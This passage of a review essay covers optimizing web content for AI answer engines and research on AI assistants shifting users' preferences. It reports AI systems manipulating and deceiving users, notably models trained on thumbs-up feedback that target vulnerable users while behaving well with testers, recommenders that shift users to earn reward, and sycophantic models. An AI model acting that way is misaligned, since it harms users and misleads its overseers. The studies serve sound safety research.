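The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of about 41 per cent, and Martinez complains that people often present it as a general promise of success in ChatGPT. But Aggarwal and colleagues had already given the model the page, so they tested only how the model used it, not whether the model would find it. The shares also add up to 100 per cent, so one source can gain only if others lose. When pages added references to credible sources, the fifth Google result more than doubled its share, while the first lost 30 per cent of its share.

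Researchers have since moved from fixed tips to software. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduced AutoGEO, which infers an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match them. According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), the field now also covers competing optimizers, ways to detect optimized text and defences against it.

More realistic tests have mostly lowered expectations. In C-SEO Bench, which Martinez describes, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area clearly helped, and the gains shrank as more pages used the same technique. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) included the retrieval and ranking steps that earlier tests had left out. Martinez reports that optimizing only the body text there made pages about 9 per cent less likely to reach the top 20 and 6 per cent less likely to receive a citation. A rewrite can suit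 the model that writes the answer but make the page harder to retrieve.

The evidence that GEO brings in readers is even weaker. One website changed some of its pages, and its visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold. But visits to the pages it hadn't changed also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because ChatGPT was growing.

### What if everyone keeps rewriting?

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many creators adapt repeatedly to the same AI ranking. They used six subject areas, with 20 queries in each and five to ten competing documents per query. The simulation ran for 20 rounds, using models from three different companies so that no model judged its own writing:

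1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the results.
2. **Discriminate.** A statistical model compares the top 10 per cent of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and citations. It picks the five features that best predict success, and the winners' average values become the target.
3. **Rewrite.** GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29 per cent of the other documents to bring them closer to the target, under instructions to keep the facts.
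4. **Evaluate.** At the start and every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5.

Gao and colleagues then asked whether the documents that most resembled the winners were also better. They used Spearman's ρ (rho), which measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical).

| Subject area | ρ at start | ρ after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
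|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The link between the winning features and quality weakened in all six areas, by an average of 0.068, but stayed positive. Average quality changed little in most areas, rising in retail and falling most in books. The features became a worse guide to quality, but the documents didn't generally get worse, which is roughly what the cautious version of Goodhart's law predicts. The documents also didn't become much more alike, even though "homogenization" is part of the name CHASE.

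The link between quality and resemblance to the winners (ρ) was weak to begin with, averaging 0.12, and it didn't decline steadily. In news, ρ was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, so if the simulation had stopped there, only five of the six areas would have shown a decline. Because ρ doesn't compare quality with the ranking itself, it isn't direct evidence that Gemini began ranking worse documents higher.

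Repeatedly rewriting a document might weaken the link whatever the target. To check this, Gao and colleagues ran a control in three areas with randomly chosen targets. With random targets, ρ rose by 0.001 in retail and 0.014 in debate, and fell by 0.036 in news. With the real targets, it fell by 0.047 in retail, 0.065 in debate and 0.104 in news. This supports their view that optimizing for the ranking caused most of the decline, although ρ in the debate control started at 0.009, so there was almost no link to weaken.

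Real creators get a much noisier signal than the simulated ones did, and real companies update their ranking systems. An audit found invented facts in only 3.4 per cent of the rewrites, but the simulated creators were instructed to keep to the facts, and a marketer who needs a statistic might not follow that instruction. The simulation also contains no people whose goals could change, so it can only show adaptation.

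### Etsy listings that suit AI agents

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), of the University of Chicago, looked for similar changes in a real market, using more than six million listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. About one million of the listings dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A mecha-nudge is a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people.

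GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each listing. One model was then trained to predict these decisions from the listing's text, and another to predict them without it. The difference in how well they predicted, measured in bits, is how much the text reveals about the AI's decision. The maximum is 1 bit when half the decisions are selections. The text of the older listings revealed 0.645 bits and that of the newer ones 0.143 bits more, which is 40 per cent of the largest possible increase.

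More bits mean the AI's decision is easier to predict, but not necessarily that the AI is more likely to choose the listing. The word "junk", for instance, made decisions more predictable, presumably because it made rejection more likely.

The figure jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, fell back over the following year, and rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search tool that could see live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have lost interest because they realized ChatGPT knew only old listings. Their account explains the second rise better than the first, because ChatGPT couldn't browse Etsy in its early months and probably few shoppers were asking it what to buy there.

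AI copywriting doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the figure rose by only 0.018 bits when Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings. A general change in online text is also an unlikely cause, since the figure didn't change in official drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates. The effect was larger than average for electronics, but there was no clear effect for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike AI involvement.

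Even so, nobody knows what the sellers intended. Some may have written for AI agents on purpose, while others may have copied successful shops. Selection could also have played a part, since sellers whose style happened to suit AI agents may have done better. Among the newer listings, an extra bit was associated with about 15.5 per cent more reviews, a rough sign of sales, even after controlling for the seller and the listing's age. The data also come from a single snapshot in November 2025, so they leave out older listings that sellers had already removed.

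*The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary of the research by the Chicago Booth business school, reports no notable tradeoff for human readers so far. In a survey, the information people could use fell by 0.015 bits, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.044 to a rise of 0.014. Respondents estimated how well another person could guess their choice from the listing. That tests whether the text is still informative, but not whether people enjoy reading it or are happy with what they buy.

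### Who is working to be visible to AI?

Organizations sometimes state their aims more openly than Etsy sellers do. For its 2026 trends report, the Reuters Institute asked 280 news leaders where they would put more or less effort that year. The share planning more work on AI platforms was 61 percentage points higher than the share planning less. For traditional Google SEO, the share planning less was 25 points higher than the share planning more.

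These were plans, and many publishers have done little. Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* reports that 40 per cent of publishers surveyed had not changed their strategy to suit AI answers, and another 13 per cent didn't know what the terms used for this kind of change meant.

Some organizations have created jobs for getting their content into AI answers. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of interviews from the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO*, reports that the sports site The Athletic has a director of global SEO and AI search. It also reports that the news company Axios tests questions users might ask and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. Outside news, *Fortune 500 GEO Manager Jobs 2026* (Everything-PR, 2026) reports that Citizens Bank pays up to $171,000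 for an Answer Engine Optimization Manager. Comparable evidence for universities is hard to find.

Pachal (2026), in *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*, describes public relations teams that track how often AI systems cite individual reporters. The resulting scores favour specialists over reporters at big-name outlets, so they could reward deep knowledge of a subject, but reporters may start to watch their own scores.

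Marketing advice is much weaker evidence that companies are changing than a job or a budget. *How To Restructure Your Marketing Team & Budget For The AI-Search Era* (Shafton, 2026) explains how to move staff and money towards AI answers, but doesn't show that companies have done so. Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA told the Reuters Institute of "countless playbooks" with contradictory advice. Constantly changing results also make it hard to learn what works. In an audit that Martinez cites, only 18 per cent of the pages in Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45 per cent in its ordinary results.

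Publishers also get few readers in return. Abu-Fadel cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1 per cent of cases. According to the Reuters Institute's report, news sites got 500 times as many visits from Google search as from ChatGPT. A newsroom that chases citations anyway may have a commercial reason, even if it appears to value them for their own sake. Eeman suggests that a publisher could tell AI companies, "We are in 80% of answers", and use this to negotiate.

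Many publishers have been willing to give up some visibility. By late 2023, 48 per cent of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Blocking crawlers that fetch pages for AI answers can make a site less likely to appear in those answers. A publisher that accepts this to protect its work, or to get paid for it, hasn't made citations its main goal. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, found that managers at Axios, Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes mostly treated optimising for AI answers (GEO) as an addition to SEO.

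The Reuters Institute's report predicts that optimizing for AI will partly determine what publishers produce, but it isn't obvious which work will benefit. An Axios executive calls the company's brief, heavily structured style "incredibly LLM-friendly". Axios adopted that style years before ChatGPT, so it could gain without changing anything. Eeman thinks small outlets may do well when they have local information that few others can provide. The care-home investigation might be an example. Few people search for the subject, but a family that asks an AI assistant about a particular home could get an answer based on the reporter's work. The assistant would probably cite the newspaper, but the family wouldn't visit its site, so the newspaper would earn no advertising money towards the next investigation.

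## How could an AI assistant change what its user wants?

A woman looking for a care home for her father might tell an AI assistant that he needs "somewhere nice, not too far away". She has never chosen a care home, so she will probably work out some of her priorities during the conversation. By the end she may care most about staffing levels, which she hadn't thought about before.

An AI assistant is an AI system that answers questions, gives advice or carries out tasks for a user. Someone whose goals change after using one may simply have learned something useful. But people consult assistants week after week about work, money and friendships, and small influences could add up to preference drift, a gradual change in what people want that comes from using a system and that they haven't deliberately chosen.

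### Five routes of influence

An assistant often begins by putting a vague goal into words. If it describes what the daughter wants as "a safe home with good inspection ratings", she may adopt that description and forget that she had also pictured a garden. U.S. News similarly gave law school applicants a definition of "best". *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks about it. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same.

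The assistant may then suggest one home as the default. This works like the top search result, except that the daughter may never see the rest of the list. She may also be content with the suggestion, as Mary was with whichever health plan her employer picked, and so have no reason to look further.

An assistant's praise, like a view count, rewards some choices more than others. A user who shares a business plan and a poem might write more plans if the assistant responds more warmly to the plan. But while a view count records what an audience did, the assistant's enthusiasm may reflect only what people liked to hear during its training.

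Assistants also make some pursuits more productive, which shifts effort toward them, much as a ranking reward does. Suppose someone divides 100 spare hours between writing and the piano and values both equally, with the same diminishing returns as the news outlet in the earlier example. If an assistant doubles what each hour of writing produces, the best split moves from 50/50 to about 67 hours of writing and 33 of piano. The total value rises from 14.1 to 17.3, so they are better off by their own standards, whereas the outlet that chased traffic lost mission value. Drift would begin only if the extra writing made the piano matter less to them. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that it could, since people often value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, especially if their first preference was weak.

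Finally, an assistant with a memory can act on goals it has inferred. It might accept evening meetings for a user who always used to accept them but now has a baby. The closest parallel is a recommender system that engineers keep retraining on clicks it helped to produce. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this loop with two changing quantities, the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them. At each step, the estimate moves part of the way towards the user's current values, while the assistant's influence pulls those values part of the way back towards the estimate.

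If the user's circumstances change steadily, their values always lag a little behind. Leaving out friends and random changes, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies this lag by

1 + p/u

where p is the strength of the assistant's pull and u is the speed at which its picture updates. With p = 0.1 and u = 0.05, the lag triples. Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant more when its picture matches their values, even if both have fallen out of step with the world. The model assumes that the assistant pulls on its user, so it can't tell us how strong the pull is in real life.

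Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses a philosopher's example: the same eyelid movement could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. Someone who orders a takeaway every night may love takeaways, or may hate ordering them but have no time to cook.

### How an assistant differs from a ranking

People who use an assistant usually have no public score. The daughter has no rivals to keep up with, so she doesn't face the pressure that trapped law school deans. If Voinea is right that capture goes further where anyone can compare the scores, the lack of a public score should make assistants less dangerous than league tables.

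But when a score is published, people can also see the standard they are judged by. Deans could read the U.S. News formula and complain about it, and the writers at LaPlace could object together when their managers proposed individual traffic targets. A user who gets slightly warmer replies about some plans than others has no formula to object to and no colleagues who get the same replies.

Conversations with an assistant are also private and personalized. Unlike the metrics that Nguyen criticizes, an assistant can adjust to one person's circumstances, but also to whatever persuades that person. Friends who might notice a change in someone's opinions don't see the conversations that led to it.

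A few models serve a very large number of people. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and the way it usually discusses careers leads one in 200 to choose a different career than they otherwise would. That is 500,000 people, each of whom would reasonably see the choice as their own. Schmer-Galunder compares the spread of a single outlook through AI to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil deteriorated, and the damage became visible only after several generations. This is only an analogy, but it illustrates why early benefits to users wouldn't rule out a later loss of variety in their outlooks.

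### When does it pay to change the user?

An assistant could have these effects by accident. Researchers have also asked when a system trained to satisfy people would score better by changing what they want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and these preferences started near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. One recommender maximized engagement at the next step. Another maximized it over the whole period using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on rewards.

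The table shows each recommender's total score under three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

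The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items it showed them had slightly negative value under their starting preferences. The penalized version was also rewarded for showing items that users would have valued under the other two sets of preferences. It got about 30 per cent less engagement, but its items were worth far more under both of those sets.

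A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from records of what users saw and chose. A penalized recommender trained on these estimates still did much better on the three scores combined than an unpenalized one, 15.52 against 3.36. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users would benefit the recommender. It shows that ordinary training can produce a recommender that changes users under those conditions, but not how common the conditions are.

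Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the analysis to AI systems in general. A Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, specifies the situation, the available actions, where each action leads and how much reward it brings. Their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state of mind, which then determines how the person rates what happens next.

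Suppose a user who likes detailed explanations talks to an assistant over ten periods. Detailed answers earn an approval score of 0.6 in each period. The assistant could instead steer the user towards quick answers. Doing so would earn only 0.4 in the first period, because the user still prefers depth, but 0.9 in every later period.

| | Keep giving detail | Shift the user to quick answers |
|---|---|---|
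| Approval in period 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Approval in each later period | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total approval | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Total by the user's original preferences | 6.0 | 3.1 |

Training that maximizes total approval would favour the shift. Over ten periods, the shift produces more total approval as long as later approval exceeds about 0.62, barely more than detailed answers were already getting. The last row assumes that the user's original preferences value each quick answer at 0.3, so by those preferences the second path is worth 0.4 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.1.

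Carroll and colleagues call the total in the third row real-time reward, because the person rates each moment by the preferences they have then. In their own, starker example, an AI loses 100 points by turning a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but Bob then awards it 100 points each time it shows him another conspiracy. By the third step, the AI has gained more points than it lost.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences would protect both users, but it causes other problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the AI would have a reason to keep him one, even if he started to have doubts. Another character, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

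Training a system to look only one period ahead would remove the incentive in the ten-period example, where the shift becomes worthwhile after two periods. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately, and users stop trusting the recommendations only later. A system that looks further ahead can take that loss of trust into account. No single time horizon therefore removes every incentive to influence people.

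Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test and is often the only option that does.

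They also point out that the numbers alone can't show whether an influence is good. Suppose the user wanted long explanations because they were anxious about missing something, and quick answers freed up their evenings. The table would be the same, but most people would call the change an improvement.

### Which training signals could create the incentive?

The most direct way is through training on users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, in settings based on everyday use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a tester who checked 50 random users would have about a 36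 per cent chance of missing all the vulnerable ones.

That is strong evidence that maximizing thumbs-ups can be dangerous, at least with simulated users, but weaker evidence of preference drift, because a model can trick someone into a good rating without changing what they want.

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, since the rater judges the response after reading it. But a rater who sees one response can't reward a model for slowly changing another person over ten weeks. Standard RLHF therefore gives more reason to expect sycophancy than the gradual influence in the ten-period example.

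The incentive would be closer to the one in that example if a company trained an assistant on how often people came back or how long they stayed, since people who have become easier to please may come back more often and stay longer. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument about recommenders that maximize clicks over time. Ignoring thumbs-ups in training would not necessarily remove the incentive. If a company tested several versions of a model and released whichever kept the most subscribers, it could still select for the same behaviour.

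Long-term training on a fixed record of a user's preferences carries the opposite risk, that the assistant could keep the user from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences Charlie had when he signed up. If he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought at that time, the chatbot might keep encouraging them, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

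### Can designers limit the influence?

Kanwal and Tran treat preference change as a control problem, like keeping an aircraft within safe limits while the wind pushes it. Their model tracks the state of the world, the user's beliefs and the user's preferences, which it divides into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to broad values. The AI's actions and the way designers have arranged the interaction both influence how the world, beliefs and preferences develop. In the ten-period example, the quick answer is an action by the AI, while an approval button is part of the designers' arrangement. The distinction matters for responsibility because a company could retrain the model and leave the button in place.

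The assistant should then improve the user's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set a person's momentary wants against their deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move preferences too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
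- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

In the ten-period example, reflective endorsement would not prevent the shift, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, and by then the user likes quick answers. Bounded influence could prevent it. If the user would otherwise have kept valuing quick answers at 0.3, the shift puts their preferences 0.6 away from that baseline for nine periods, or 5.4 in total. Designers could limit the distance at any one time, the total, or both.

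Designers would still have to choose the baseline. Comparing a student with someone who had no help would count good teaching as excessive influence, so Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational assistant might use a human tutor as the baseline. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, is not yet a working method. It leaves open how to measure preferences, set the limits and even divide preferences into layers.

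### Who supplies the words?

Limits on preference change could miss the influence an assistant has earlier, when people are describing what they want. For example, a user might tell an assistant that work has felt flat lately. The assistant could call this burnout, which suggests rest, or a lack of growth, which suggests a course or a promotion. Neither description is false, but each makes some wishes easier to recognize than others.

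Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, calls the large-scale version of this "linguistic value capture". The argument starts with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people interpret their needs using shared values, which they can revise only together, by giving each other reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor adds that people judge their desires with words such as "noble" and "contemptible", which they learn from a community. Chatbots now take part in these conversations. Monti argues that a chatbot can change how people see their needs but can't be changed in return, because it has no life of its own to reflect on and can't revise the rules its developers set.

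Nguyen's standard cases involve a simplified value, such as a step count. Monti argues that a chatbot can capture values without simplifying them, because it adapts its language to each user. This could make capture harder to recognize, since nuanced advice seems so unlike a league table. But Monti's cases may not fit Nguyen's definition, which requires one explicit version of a value to take over unmodified, because a chatbot's vocabulary can change from one conversation to the next.

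Monti worries that whoever controls the models gains arbitrary power over the words in which citizens think and deliberate. A developer could, for instance, filter out certain political opinions, and the public would have no say. Monti also cites research showing that the values models express are erratic and depend heavily on context. If that is still true, models that nobody deliberately steers may push people in many directions at once. Capture would more plausibly come from a company or government that deliberately trained a model to use one vocabulary consistently.

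### Could an assistant help people pursue their own goals?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose some control through AI far less capable than superintelligence. An assistant could also give people more control under this definition. Someone who has wanted for years to contest an unfair bill, learn Portuguese or write a family history may finally do so with an assistant's help, without any change in what they want.

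An assistant can also help people set goals. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that inaccurate theories about learning shaped what students wanted from their education, and that correcting those beliefs changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Banning all influence would prevent assistants from giving much of the help that people seek.

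Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, makes the most detailed case for an assistant that helps people live by their own values. The assistant would keep two revisable pictures of its user, one of who they are and one of who they hope to become, and give advice that helps them move from the first toward the second. The main difficulty, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem, is that an assistant that sticks to the user's original values will resist real growth, while one that accepts every new statement at face value will help people talk themselves out of their commitments.

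Suppose an AI assistant's user is an aspiring vegetarian staying with a generous host who serves meat. The assistant recommends declining the meat, and the user replies that vegetarianism isn't important to them. The assistant may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user may have changed their mind, or the user may just want the meal.

Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the user and the advisor both have to give reasons. The advisor points out the conflict with what the user said before and asks what has changed. A sudden, drastic change needs more support than a small, well-explained one. The user doesn't have to prove that eating meat is right, only that their values have changed. Guilt about the meal would suggest a lapse, while a feeling that vegetarianism is no longer part of who they are would suggest a real change, though neither is conclusive. The advisor can't stop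 the user from eating the meal, but it can wait for a reason before revising its view of what the user values.

In the ten-period example, a co-reasoning assistant would notice that the user had begun to approve of quick answers and ask whether they had lost interest in detail or were just busy that week. The question would alert the user to a shift they hadn't noticed. But asking would probably earn less approval than silently giving shorter answers, so a company that trained its assistant only on approval might train it not to ask.

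The method favours people who can explain themselves. Many real changes begin as a feeling that someone can't yet justify, and Lang accepts that a user may have no clear answer. The advisor should then leave its picture of the user unchanged for now, but its advice will keep following the user's old values, which is the lag that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

Lang also discusses the risk that users will trust the advisor's account of them more than their own. A person who is told that they have always valued security may believe it and start living that way, which makes the claim true. The risk is greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable, or who consult the advisor constantly. Lang suggests that advisors should by default stick to factual claims, worded with as little bias as possible, and points out that advertisers and political campaigns already influence people with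 much less consent.

That default would help, but the co-reasoning would still be in the assistant's words. If the assistant calls the vegetarian's dinner a "lapse", it has already suggested one answer to the question. A more careful assistant could ask the user to describe the change before offering its own description.

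## What have studies of AI users found so far?

Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in human speech soon after its release. Researchers can measure this change by comparing new recordings with the many older ones that exist. Nobody kept a similar record of what people wanted from life before they began using AI assistants. Most of the evidence on opinions, choices and goals therefore comes from experiments, many of which lasted less than an hour.

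### Wording and ideas

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects the main results on wording. One team studied about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. It estimated how speakers' vocabulary would have developed without ChatGPT, and attributed the rise in certain words to the model. An analysis of unusual vocabulary suggests that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

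The figure for abstracts mostly shows that researchers let AI edit their work. Speech is better evidence that people picked up the words themselves, although someone giving a talk may be reading a script that AI helped to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared unscripted speech from before and after 2022. Most of the AI-associated words became moderately more common, without the sharp spikes seen in writing. Some of the words may already have been spreading, in which case AI only sped up their spread. To settle the question, researchers would have to track individual speakers and how much AI-written language each encountered.

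AI writing help can change which views other people think a writer holds. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without help from one of three leading models. Readers of the assisted paragraphs got a distorted impression of the writers and their opinions.

AI may also affect which subjects people work on. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, later published in *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar topics lie close together, then measured how much of that space a sample of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than the others, and the difference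 appeared in more than 70 per cent of subfields. AI use was also associated with 22 per cent less engagement among scientists with one another's work. However, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

We can learn little about AI assistants from these results, because most of the papers used older methods such as image classifiers. The data on language models are consistent with the pattern but still preliminary. The study also doesn't prove that AI narrowed anyone's interests. AI methods need a lot of data, so papers that use them would cluster in data-rich subjects even if every scientist had kept their old interests.

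An AI tool that supplies missing data can have the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had also moved towards these less-studied proteins.

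### Opinions

In the classic experiment on opinions, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, cite related findings that most participants didn't notice such influence and that warnings didn't reduce it.

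Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people straight after they had finished writing, so the shift might have faded by the next day. Later trials tested whether such shifts last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking, for nine minutes on average, to a model trying to persuade them. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect.

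*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14 per cent of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, and the human persuaders' effect had lasted no better.

Changes in moral judgements seem to have been more durable, at least over two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from fixed moral rules and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall. They measured participants' moral leanings a week before the conversations, right after and two weeks later. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. A gap of 0.2 is usually called small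 and 0.8 large.

| Moral leaning | Gap right after | Gap two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Towards fixed rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Towards overall well-being | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe this as deep internalization. That seems too strong, because participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered what they had decided. But in a second experiment, the shift carried over to participants' views on social policies, which memory of the dilemmas can't explain.

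*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a 2026 study of 53 people. Each discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that wasn't. Where the chatbot was trying to change them, people's judgements shifted by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Their views on how severely to punish the behaviour didn't change. The shift may have grown because participants kept thinking about the arguments. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

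In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which way to shift people's views. The ordinary chatbot in the last experiment had no effect on moral judgements. The results therefore support Monti's worry about a company or government that deliberately trains a model to favour one outlook. They are much weaker evidence that everyday use changes opinions by accident.

### Choices

An assistant with no position of its own can still influence a decision by taking the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

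In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half got a model that affirmed what they had done, and the other half got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those with the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, and the effect on willingness to make amends was two to three times as large.

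Telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI made no clear difference. People also trusted the affirming model more and were more eager to use it again, which gives a company a reason to keep it affirming. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues suggests one possible reason for the effect, which is that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how they might see things.

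The experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation. Nobody checked whether they apologised.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin makes a different objection, that the effect of a chatbot depends on what people would have done without it. In one of the experiments, the comparison model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The humans in the 49 per cent comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Most people with a problem at home probably talk instead to a friend or partner, who may be at least as likely to take their side.

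In the live experiment, willingness to make amends was about 4.9 with the critical model and 4.4 with the affirming one. If a talk with a sympathetic friend would have left it at 4.2, the affirming model made an apology slightly more likely than the friend would have. If the friend would have left it at 4.7, the model did harm. The experiment would have produced the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether the affirming model was better or worse than a friend.

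Tappin cites research on loneliness in which talking to GPT-3 for fifteen minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts didn't help. How useful the chatbot looks therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with. Those alternatives may also change as more people use AI, since the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

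The objection is a good reason not to conclude from the *Science* study that AI has made people worse at apologising. But it doesn't weaken the narrower finding that an affirming model and a critical one lead to different intentions, which is what a company needs to know when choosing how its assistant should respond. Tappin accepts that the study was well designed to measure this difference.

In the persuasion trial with human experts, which involved 2,888 people, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate real money to Save the Children, while a control group talked about something else. These conversations could win donations at the time, but when the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the fundraisers or the AI.

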